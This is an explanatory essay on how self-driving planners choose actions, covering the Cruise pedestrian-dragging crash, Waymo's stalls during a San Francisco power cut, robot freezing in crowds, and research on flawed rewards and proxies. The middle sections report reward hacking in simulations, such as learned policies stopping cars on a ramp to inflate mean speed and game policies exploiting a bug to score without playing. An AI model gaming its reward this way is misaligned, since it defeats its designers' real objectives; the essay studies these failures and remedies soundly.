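On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped with her underneath it, and then drove on. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the causes, and Cruise (2024) released the findings, with parts redacted, to California's utilities regulator.

The woman was crossing against the signal and had paused in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which braked a quarter of a second before reaching her and struck her at 18.6 mph. The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

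Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on how severe it estimated the collision to be. Its responses included an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is, and a milder "outermost lane stop", in which the car first moves to the edge of the road, out of the traffic. That move was meant to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that engineers design an automated vehicle to reach when it cannot or should not continue. The name is misleading because the remaining risk need not be minimal. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

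Two recognition failures led the robotaxi to move. The woman was so close to its front that the lidar sensors could detect little of her except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for the milder response. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Exponent treats the side-impact error as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting the first error would have led to an emergency stop, and correcting the map would probably also have kept the car still, because the software would then have treated its position as a suitable place to stop.

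The fixed rule was a separate weakness. In choosing a response, the software treated anything it hit that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable person, so its trouble classifying the woman didn't affect the choice. After a side impact with something it was treating as a person, the rule still let the car drive off without anyone checking, even though a person struck by the side of a car can also end up near its wheels.

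The rule also acted on a single best guess about the impact. Suppose the software had estimated a 10% chance of a frontal impact, and that such an impact would leave a person trapped underneath. If clearing the lane gains 5 points and dragging someone loses 1,000, the expected loss from moving is 100 points, far more than the gain. A planner that compared moving with staying would stay put, while a rule that follows the more likely diagnosis would pull over.

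Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds and saw that the car was already pulling over. According to Exponent, a human driver who felt such an impact would have stopped to find out what had happened. The robotaxi couldn't get out and look, but it could have waited for someone to look through its cameras, one of which showed the woman's legs throughout. The dragging ended only because she impeded the wheels, and the software registered this as a fault that required the car to stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

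### Stopped cars in a power cut

The Cruise robotaxi would have caused less harm if it had stayed where it was. But this crash alone is not enough to show that a car in doubt should always stop and ask for help.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the company accepts that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes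 videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. Waymo hasn't published the real figures, but suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute, and the power cut raises the number of requests from two a minute to fifteen. The queue then grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes for an answer.

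Waymo describes the cars as handling dark signals correctly and asking only for confirmation, so the stoppages don't look like a recognition failure. The rule for crossing was also sound. But a car that had asked for confirmation could not use the option to cross until it got an answer. Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

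Whether stopping is safe also depends on how many cars do it. One car that hesitates at a junction delays a few drivers, but dozens can block emergency vehicles and each other. An article from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

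As the power cut went on, city officials urged people to stay off the streets. Waymo suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, so it could return them to its depots in waves. Parking out of the way was a better default than stopping in a junction, though a car has to move to do it. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

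Koopman's proposal for the Cruise crash would make cars more dependent on remote staff, and that dependence caused the delays in San Francisco. The proposal is still sound, because cars rarely hit people and driving off afterwards can kill. But treating a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop is ordinary driving, and cars may have to do it thousands of times during a single power cut. Stopping to ask remote staff makes sense when moving could do great harm and few cars will need to ask at once.

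### When every path looks unsafe

A planner can also stop even when every move is available, because it judges them all to be dangerous. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the *freezing robot problem*. A robot in a crowd predicts where everyone is going, decides that every way forward is unsafe, and stops or takes needless evasive action, even though people get through the same crowd without difficulty.

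Poor prediction seems the obvious cause. With a simple method, the range of places where a person might be widens at every step into the future, and soon the ranges cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions would not solve the problem. The robot looks for the path $f_R$ with the lowest expected cost,

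$$J(f_R) = \int c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z)\; df_1 \cdots df_n$$

where $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the paths of the $n$ people, $z$ is what the robot has observed so far, and the cost $c$ covers the length of the robot's path and any collisions. If the robot knows exactly which paths $\bar f_1$ to $\bar f_n$ the people will take, the integral reduces to

$$J(f_R) = c(f_R, \bar f_1, \dots, \bar f_n)$$

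Everyone's path is now fixed, and the robot has to fit between them. As more people enter the same space, less of it stays free, so even the best path gets worse. Uncertainty about people's paths adds to the problem. In a dense enough crowd, the robot has no acceptable path left.

Suppose four people, each 60 cm wide, walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. The gaps between them and beside the walls are 12 cm each, so a robot 50 cm wide cannot pass. But the gaps add up to 60 cm, so the robot could pass if the people moved a little closer together.

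The robot misses the option in which it moves forward and people make room, because it treats their paths as settled before it chooses its own. It compares only its own possible paths, but the planner has to compare combinations of its path and theirs. More accurate measurements of people's positions and speeds would not help, though this could count as a recognition failure, since the robot mispredicts what people will do.

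Trautman considered a robot that expects everyone to give way to whatever path it chooses, and rejected it as obnoxious and potentially dangerous. His method instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and looks for the most probable set of paths for everybody at once:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R \mid z_R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid z_i)$$

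The terms on the right after $\psi$ are separate predictions for the robot and each person, based on the observations of each. The factor $\psi$ makes a combination less probable if it brings two of them close together. For a pair at distance $d$, it is based on

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect and $h$ its range. With $\alpha = 0.99$, this equals 0.01 if the two meet and about 0.4 if they are a distance $h$ apart. The formula doesn't specify who should step aside, so the most probable combination can be one in which everyone adjusts slightly. If someone walks straight on regardless, the new observations come to outweigh the expected cooperation, and the robot goes round.

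### The cafeteria experiment and later replies

Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs through a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely about twice as often as the basic version of his method, and more than three times as often as the best version, which also modelled people's likely destinations. In one run, a robot that expected no cooperation hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way. A planner that mainly reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. At densities close to one person per square metre, the best version of Trautman's method performed about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control.

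The experiment is good evidence for the idea in that setting, but the robot was slow and overhead cameras tracked everyone's position. *Frozone* (2020) criticizes several early solutions for a similar reason. They relied on fixed cameras or simulation, so they avoided problems such as losing sight of people as the robot moves. The paper offers a more practical method for reducing freezing.

Other researchers mostly accepted the diagnosis and worked on how to model cooperation. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) keeps the joint prediction but learns it from recordings of pedestrians, to make the robot move more naturally. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) distinguishes freezing caused by growing uncertainty from freezing caused by a planner that expects no cooperation. It agrees that better prediction alone cannot solve the problem.

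*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that joint planning often assumes cooperation, as though the robot and the people shared one objective and a central planner directed them all. The paper proposes using game theory to model each of them as deciding independently. This matters most when interests conflict, for example when two people would each prefer the other to step aside.

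All of this work concerns robots among pedestrians, but a car can face the same problem. A car behind the delivery van may wait indefinitely if oncoming traffic is steady and it expects no driver to slow down. But expecting others to cooperate, or to keep moving, is riskier at driving speeds. In San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did leave its lane, but oncoming traffic made her stop in the next one, where the Nissan hit her.

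### Why engineers keep the set small

Engineers have good reason to restrict a car's options, because they can test a short list of moves and predict what the car will do. Cruise's cars had five levels of response to faults. At the mildest level, the car kept working until the end of its shift. At the second, it finished its trip and returned for repair. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed to a stop while avoiding places such as junctions, and at the fifth, for the most serious faults, it stopped quickly in its lane.

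Trying five responses in each of 1,000 test scenes takes 5,000 trials. SparseDriveV2's 262,144 possible paths allow nearly 69 billion pairs of successive choices. Many of these pairs are almost identical, but nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Predictable behaviour also helps the people around the car. A driver following a robotaxi is safer if the robotaxi doesn't brake hard without cause, and a fire crew needs to know whether a stopped car might move. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. That training would be much harder if the cars could respond to an emergency in thousands of ways.

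But testing a manoeuvre doesn't test the decision to use it. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. The car pulled over much as its designers intended, and it would probably have passed a test of that manoeuvre on a clear road. The designers would have had to test the manoeuvre in situations where the car had misjudged what had just happened to discover the danger. A short list of manoeuvres doesn't reduce the number of such situations.

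A restricted system also needs a person or another system to take the actions it can't. Uber relied on an employee who was looking away. Waymo relied on remote staff who could not keep up with the requests. Cruise had remote staff too, but its robotaxi moved before they could intervene. As the NTSB concluded about Uber, the danger posed by a test system's limitations depends on the safeguards around it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving, so the car could brake without depending on Uber's planner.

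## Does a wider choice of actions make a flawed objective worse?

A short list of options is easier to test, but it can hide a flawed objective. The car that gave too little weight to crash risk still drove safely behind the delivery van as long as it had no option to squeeze past. Adding options could therefore make a harmless flaw in the objective dangerous. If the objective is sound, though, new options can only help. Researchers have studied both effects in simulations and proofs.

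### Cars that learned not to merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests in four simulators whether more capable policies do more damage when the reward is flawed. In one, cars driven by a learned policy share the highway with simulated human drivers. In the others, a policy sets COVID restrictions for a city, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

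For each simulator, Pan and colleagues defined a *true reward* to represent the overall objective, then trained policies on deliberately flawed proxies. Some of the nine proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights. Others measured something different from what mattered, or measured it in only part of the area. Because the researchers knew both rewards, they could see when a policy scored well on the proxy but poorly on the true reward.

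They first varied the size of the policy's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
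| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is the proxy that used mean speed instead of commute time. Cars on a ramp had to join a busy highway, and the policy controlled the acceleration of some of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The mean speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, no longer had to slow down. But the people on the ramp were stuck, so the mean commute got longer.

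An invented example shows how mean speed can improve while the mean trip takes longer. Suppose 19 cars drive along a 3 km stretch at 30 metres per second, and another waits on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 drive at 27 metres per second and each trip takes 111 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the mean speed is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5 metres per second, which is a better score. But once the car has waited a little over five minutes, the mean trip time exceeds 111 seconds, and it keeps increasing as long as the car waits.

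The small networks controlled cars that could brake just as hard, so those cars could also have stopped. Larger networks could represent more complicated policies, and training found one that used the brakes to stop. Pan and colleagues describe capability as the range of policies that training can effectively search. Both a bigger network and a longer list of actions widen that range.

The sudden drops are a problem for testing because a designer who tries out small networks sees the proxy and the true reward rise together, with no warning that a larger network will switch to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the switch by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy they trusted. For the mean-speed proxy, their three detectors rated a bad policy as more abnormal than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

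The researchers chose the flaws, so five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often flawed rewards fail in practice. The insulin result also depends on what counts as the true reward. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, so the case counts as a failure only for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment.

### What finer control did on its own

Pan and colleagues also varied network size, training time and the quality of the policy's information. When they trained Riverraid policies for longer on the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Larger networks had not exposed this flaw. In the COVID simulator, testing more of the population gave the policy better information, but the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

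The remaining experiment, in the traffic simulator, is the most relevant to the range of actions a car can choose from. It rounded the acceleration that the policy chose to the nearest multiple of a step size $\varepsilon$. With a step of 1, a car can accelerate at 0, 1 or 2, and with a step of 0.5 it can also choose 0.5 or 1.5. As the steps became finer, with the network kept the same size, the proxy score stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

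That result supports the worry about wider choice. Many policies may earn about the same proxy score but differ in their true reward, and finer control may have changed which of them training settled on. This explanation is more likely than finer control letting the policy exploit the proxy better, which should have raised the proxy score but didn't. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about planners with more kinds of path, because it added intermediate values of an action the car already had, not a new manoeuvre such as going round an obstacle.

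### When can nobody hack a proxy?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how well a system optimises it. One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot therefore earns more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though its owner would prefer the two rooms.

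They call two reward functions *hackable* if they disagree in this way about any pair of policies the system could follow. If $J_1(\pi)$ is the expected total under the first reward and $J_2(\pi)$ under the second, the definition requires two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

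Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the options available. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for only one room. The owner now values all three choices equally, and neither the owner nor the reward ranks doing nothing above cleaning a room. The disagreement is gone, although the reward hasn't changed.

The conflict between the reward and the owner's preferences returns if the robot can act at random. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or do nothing, it earns 0.5 points of reward on average, and the outcome is worth an average of 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the bedroom earns 0 points but is worth 1 to the owner. The coin toss therefore earns more reward, even though the owner would prefer that the robot clean the bedroom.

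Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this always happens. When a system may choose any policy, including those that act at random, an unhackable proxy has to be either *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same score, or *equivalent* to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies in exactly the same order. (The only other possibility is that the true reward is itself trivial.)

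The coin toss contains the main idea of the proof. An unhackable, non-trivial pair of rewards must share a best policy and a worst one. Give the worst policy the value 0 and the best the value 1, and place every other policy in between, at $\alpha$ by the true reward and at $\beta$ by the proxy. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, consider a policy that draws lots between the best and the worst, and picks the best with probability

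$$\delta = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

This policy has the value $\delta$ on both scales, so it lies above the original policy on one scale and below it on the other, which is a disagreement. For the bedroom, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, so $\delta$ is 0.5. There are no such disagreements only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for all policies, and then the two rewards are equivalent.

Drawing lots once and sticking to the outcome takes memory, which many policies lack. Skalse and colleagues show that the finding also holds for policies that respond only to the present situation, even if a system uses only policies close to the best or only policies that hardly ever act at random.

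The result changes if the set of policies is finite. Every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies lead to different behaviour. The robot with the small battery has a finite set of policies, provided that it can't choose its actions at random.

### What the theorem means for a planner

A planner that always takes the highest-scoring path from a fixed list is deterministic. If it also distinguishes only a finite number of situations, it belongs to the finite case, so a safe simplified score exists for it, but the designers would still have to find that score.

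Skalse and colleagues analyzed an example with two situations and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings of these policies. For each of the 12, a simplified reward can treat exactly one pair of policies as equal, and which pair depends on the ranking. The designer must therefore know the true ranking before choosing the right simplification. A planner that chooses among 4,096 paths in each of two situations has almost 17 million deterministic policies, and the more varied they are, the harder it is to simplify the reward safely.

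An unhackable proxy can also be a poor guide. Suppose cleaning the kitchen is worth 3 points to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the attic 1, but the proxy gives 1 point for each. If the battery lasts for only one room, the proxy is unhackable because it treats the three rooms as equal, but the robot may clean the attic every day. A battery that lasts for all three rooms gives the robot more options and makes the proxy hackable, since it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone. Yet a robot that maximises the proxy will now clean all three rooms, which is exactly what the owner wants.

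One disagreement is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or concerns policies that training would never find, so the theorem doesn't predict that a car with a hackable score will drive badly. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and note that people have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. But the theorem does mean that designers who simplify the overall objective can't prove the result safe for every policy, so they have to limit either the policies available or how hard the system optimises.

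### Objectives that leave something out

We can make a more specific prediction when an objective omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it changes the world to increase that proxy for as long as it can.

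If the proxy counts progress but not comfort, trading a little comfort for a little more progress raises the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

That is not always a disaster, and their main theorem sets out when it is. The theorem assumes that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if people gain less and less from each extra unit of an attribute, while each unit requires giving up at least as much of other attributes as the one before. Under this assumption, the robot eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result applies to every incomplete proxy and every method of optimising it.

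A small example, adapted from one of theirs about content recommendation, shows the path to that result. A car's value to its passenger is progress $P$ plus comfort $K$, and the two are limited by

$$P^2 + K^2 \le 100$$

with neither below zero. The proxy counts only progress.

| Progress | Most comfort possible | Value to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
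| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

With a flawed objective, new options can be useful up to a point and harmful after it. Pursuing the incomplete objective helps the passenger at first, because the car was too slow. Beyond 7.1 units of progress it does harm, and at 10 the passenger is worse off than at the start. If the planner's paths allow at most 7 units, the omission does almost no harm. If engineers then add faster paths, the car takes them and the ride gets worse.

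The damage in this example stays small because comfort cannot fall below zero. Damage can be unlimited only if the omitted attribute can fall without limit and the robot keeps optimising indefinitely. A car plans a few seconds ahead on a trip that ends, so the theorem's conclusion about unlimited damage doesn't transfer. The model also assumes that the robot reaches the limits of what is possible, where it can improve one attribute only by worsening another. A real planner may still be able to improve progress and comfort together, for example by predicting traffic better and braking earlier.

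One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its present level. Any gain measured by the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. In the example, the car could go faster only where that didn't make the ride less comfortable. However, designers would struggle to tell a car to preserve attributes they forgot to list.

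The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. People choose the attributes they currently care about most, let the robot improve them, and choose again. This guarantees progress only if each step is small and the robot doesn't waste resources. If it may waste them, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Software updates to a robotaxi fleet are a rough version of this remedy, although each one may change how thousands of cars drive before anyone has reviewed the result.

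### Choosing from the best tenth

A system can also limit how hard it optimises. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions human drivers take. It ranks these by the proxy, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random. It imitates the drivers at $q = 1$, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that always picks the highest-scoring action the drivers might take.

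The method limits harm that the proxy doesn't measure. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. At $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer discards nine-tenths of the distribution and makes the rest ten times as likely. So no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, and in general

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which is never less than zero. Then the expected harm is

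$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If that is 0.001, the expected harm at $q = 0.1$ is at most 0.01.

Suppose a human driver is equally likely to take any of 1,000 paths. One path does 1 unit of harm, the rest do none, and a flaw in the score ranks the harmful path highest. A maximiser always takes that path, so its expected harm is 1. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring paths, so it takes the harmful one 1% of the time and its expected harm is 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know which path is harmful, or even what kind of harm to look for.

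However, the quantilizer also rejects the top-scoring path 99% of the time when that path really is the best. A smaller $q$ gives better scores but weaker protection. At $q = 0.001$, the bound in this example is 1, so it offers no protection.

Taylor also proved that no method does better than quantilizing if all one knows about the hidden harm is that the trusted distribution causes little of it on average. Designers often know more, and the blog post *When to use quantilization* assumes that they may forget some possible failures when they write a reward, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. On that assumption, plain imitation is best for many rewards, but quantilizing is better if some fairly common actions work much better than the average one.

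Planners that compare candidate paths already do something similar. The online discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that taking the best of $N$ drawn actions works almost as well as a quantilizer. A comparable bound applies. Each draw produces a given harmful action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, so the planner chooses that action with probability at most $N \times D(a)$, and the expected harm is at most $N$ times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution's expected harm is 0.001, the bound is 0.064 with 64 candidates and above 4 with 4,096, which is uninformative if the worst possible harm is 1.

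This works only if the planner draws its candidates from a distribution that people have reason to trust. A vocabulary of paths with widely spaced end points doesn't qualify, because unusual paths are far more common in it than in human driving.

Repeated decisions are a more serious problem for driving. Suppose harm requires three unusual choices in a row. At $q = 0.1$, each can be ten times as likely as in human driving, so the whole sequence can be 1,000 times as likely. A car that plans ten times a second makes three choices in less than a third of a second. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Another solution would be to apply the limit to whole manoeuvres and have the car finish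 each one before it draws another, but a car can't always finish a manoeuvre once the traffic has changed.

### Staying close to a reference driver

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies a limit over a whole course of driving. It starts from a *reference policy* that already behaves acceptably. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward while the reference policy is acting. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

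The merging proxy fits this definition. When cars drive as people usually do, higher mean speed goes with shorter commutes. People rarely stop permanently on a ramp, so their driving provides no evidence about whether the link holds when a car does. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for the same proxy, but they measured it with policies they had trained. The two results are compatible because the correlation between rewards depends on how the cars are driven.

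Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum for the true improvement over the reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $r$ their correlation under the reference policy. $J$ is now an average reward per step, and the $\sigma$ terms put both rewards on a common scale. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the reference policy does it, averaged over everything the new policy does, minus 1.

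Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If the new policy does only half of what the reference policy does, and does it twice as often, $\chi^2$ is 1 and the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If it does only a fifth, five times as often, $\chi^2$ is 4 and the minimum is −0.25, so the true reward may fall. If it does only something that the reference policy does once in 1,000 times, $\chi^2$ is 999, and the proxy would have to improve by about 19 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any benefit.

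In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the proxy when the learned policy moved away from the reference policy. The more common version of this penalty compares the two policies' probabilities of taking each action in each situation. Theirs also compares how often the policies reach each situation, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

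The table shows the true reward in three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. Values closer to zero are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | COVID | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, best limit on actions only | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, best limit that includes situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
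| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic, the reference policy drove roughly like a person. Training on the proxy without limiting how far the policy could move from this reference made the result 25 times worse than the reference policy's. The best limit prevented this and achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. A flawed reward can therefore still improve driving if the policy doesn't move too far from behaviour that people understand.

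The figures are somewhat flattering, however, because they come from the best penalty strength tested, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked by looking at the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do that. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation with the true reward, which the designer would have to estimate from a sample of driving that people had judged.

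The limit also restricts improvement, most of all in the COVID simulator, where the best limited policy achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. Presumably the best policies there behaved quite differently from the reference policy. The guarantee doesn't apply to actions that the reference policy never takes, even if they would improve both rewards. If the reference drivers always wait behind stopped vans, a car trained under this limit has no safe way to learn that it could go round them.

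### When more options help

If the score ranks options exactly as the overall objective does, adding options can't make the choice worse. The car can still pick its old favourite, and it changes its mind only for something better:

$$A \subseteq B \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{a \in A} V(a) \le \max_{a \in B} V(a)$$

where $V$ is the true value of an option. With a flawed score, a new option does harm if it scores higher than the old favourite but has a lower true value.

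A simple model shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect score measures them exactly. A noisy score adds a random error with the same standard deviation. In a third case, the noisy score also has a loophole. One option in 1,000 has a true value of −20 but gets the top score whenever it is available. The table shows the average true value of the option the planner chooses.

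| Options compared | Perfect score | Noisy score | Noisy score with a loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −11.80 |

With ordinary noise, the planner still benefits from more options, though less than it would with a perfect score. With the loophole, more options make the outcome worse. The loophole is present only 1% of the time with ten options, so it does little damage, but it is present 63% of the time with 1,000. A wider search is just as likely to turn up an equally rare good manoeuvre, and the planner has only the score to distinguish the two.

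*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a similar flaw in language models trained on human preferences. It treats the reward as a mixture of real quality and a feature that only correlates with quality in the training data. For a car, the reward could be 0.7 times the quality of a path plus 0.3 times its closeness to the middle of the lane, with both rated from 0 to 1. A path with a quality of 0.9 and a closeness of 0 scores 0.63. If engineers add a path with a quality of 0.6 and a closeness of 1, it scores 0.72, so the car takes it and drives worse. If they then add a path with a quality of 1 and a closeness of 0.5, it scores 0.85, and the car drives better than it did at the start, even though the score still has the same flaw.

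In the video game Riverraid, the same proxy reward had both effects. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. The proxy discouraged destroying enemies, which normally earns points, but the true reward didn't fall because larger networks typically steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some policies, however, exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, so they survived without shooting or moving forward.

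Designers can close this kind of loophole by changing the score or by removing the option. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction between flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints. Designers could have based the merging cars' reward on commute time or banned stopping on the ramp. The ban would be quicker to write, but it would prevent only stopping. Cars still rewarded for mean speed might drive along the ramp at walking pace instead.

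For cars on the road, the balance between the two effects is hard to measure. Larger vocabularies of paths raised planners' NAVSIM scores, but those planners had trained on the same measures, so the gains could partly come from exploiting the score. The self-play planner that learned to go round a stopped car is better evidence that wider experience helps, because it did so in closed-loop driving. Neither result compares the proxy with a separate true reward, as Pan and colleagues could in their simulators.

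Engineers can partly check whether new options make a car's driving worse, even without a complete true reward. New options change the car's behaviour only in scenes where one of them scores higher than everything the car could do before. Before releasing a planner with more options, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes, find the scenes where their choices differ, and have people judge which path is better. If most of the changes are improvements but a few are dangerous, the dangerous ones show where the score is wrong. This review would probably miss a loophole that appears in one scene in a million, but a large fleet would still encounter it.

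## Can ranked rules or human judgement replace a single score?

Engineers who find a dangerous choice in such a review can change a weight, but a different change may be needed in the next scene. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by replacing the weights with an order of priority or with fixed limits. Others have tried to infer the objective from what people do or prefer.

### Rules in order of priority

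*Ranked objectives* are goals in order of priority, where a lower goal counts only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a version they used on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, an Aptiv company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A *rulebook* is a set of rules ordered by priority. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule can count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against harming people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so the rule still favours braking when the car can't avoid hitting someone.

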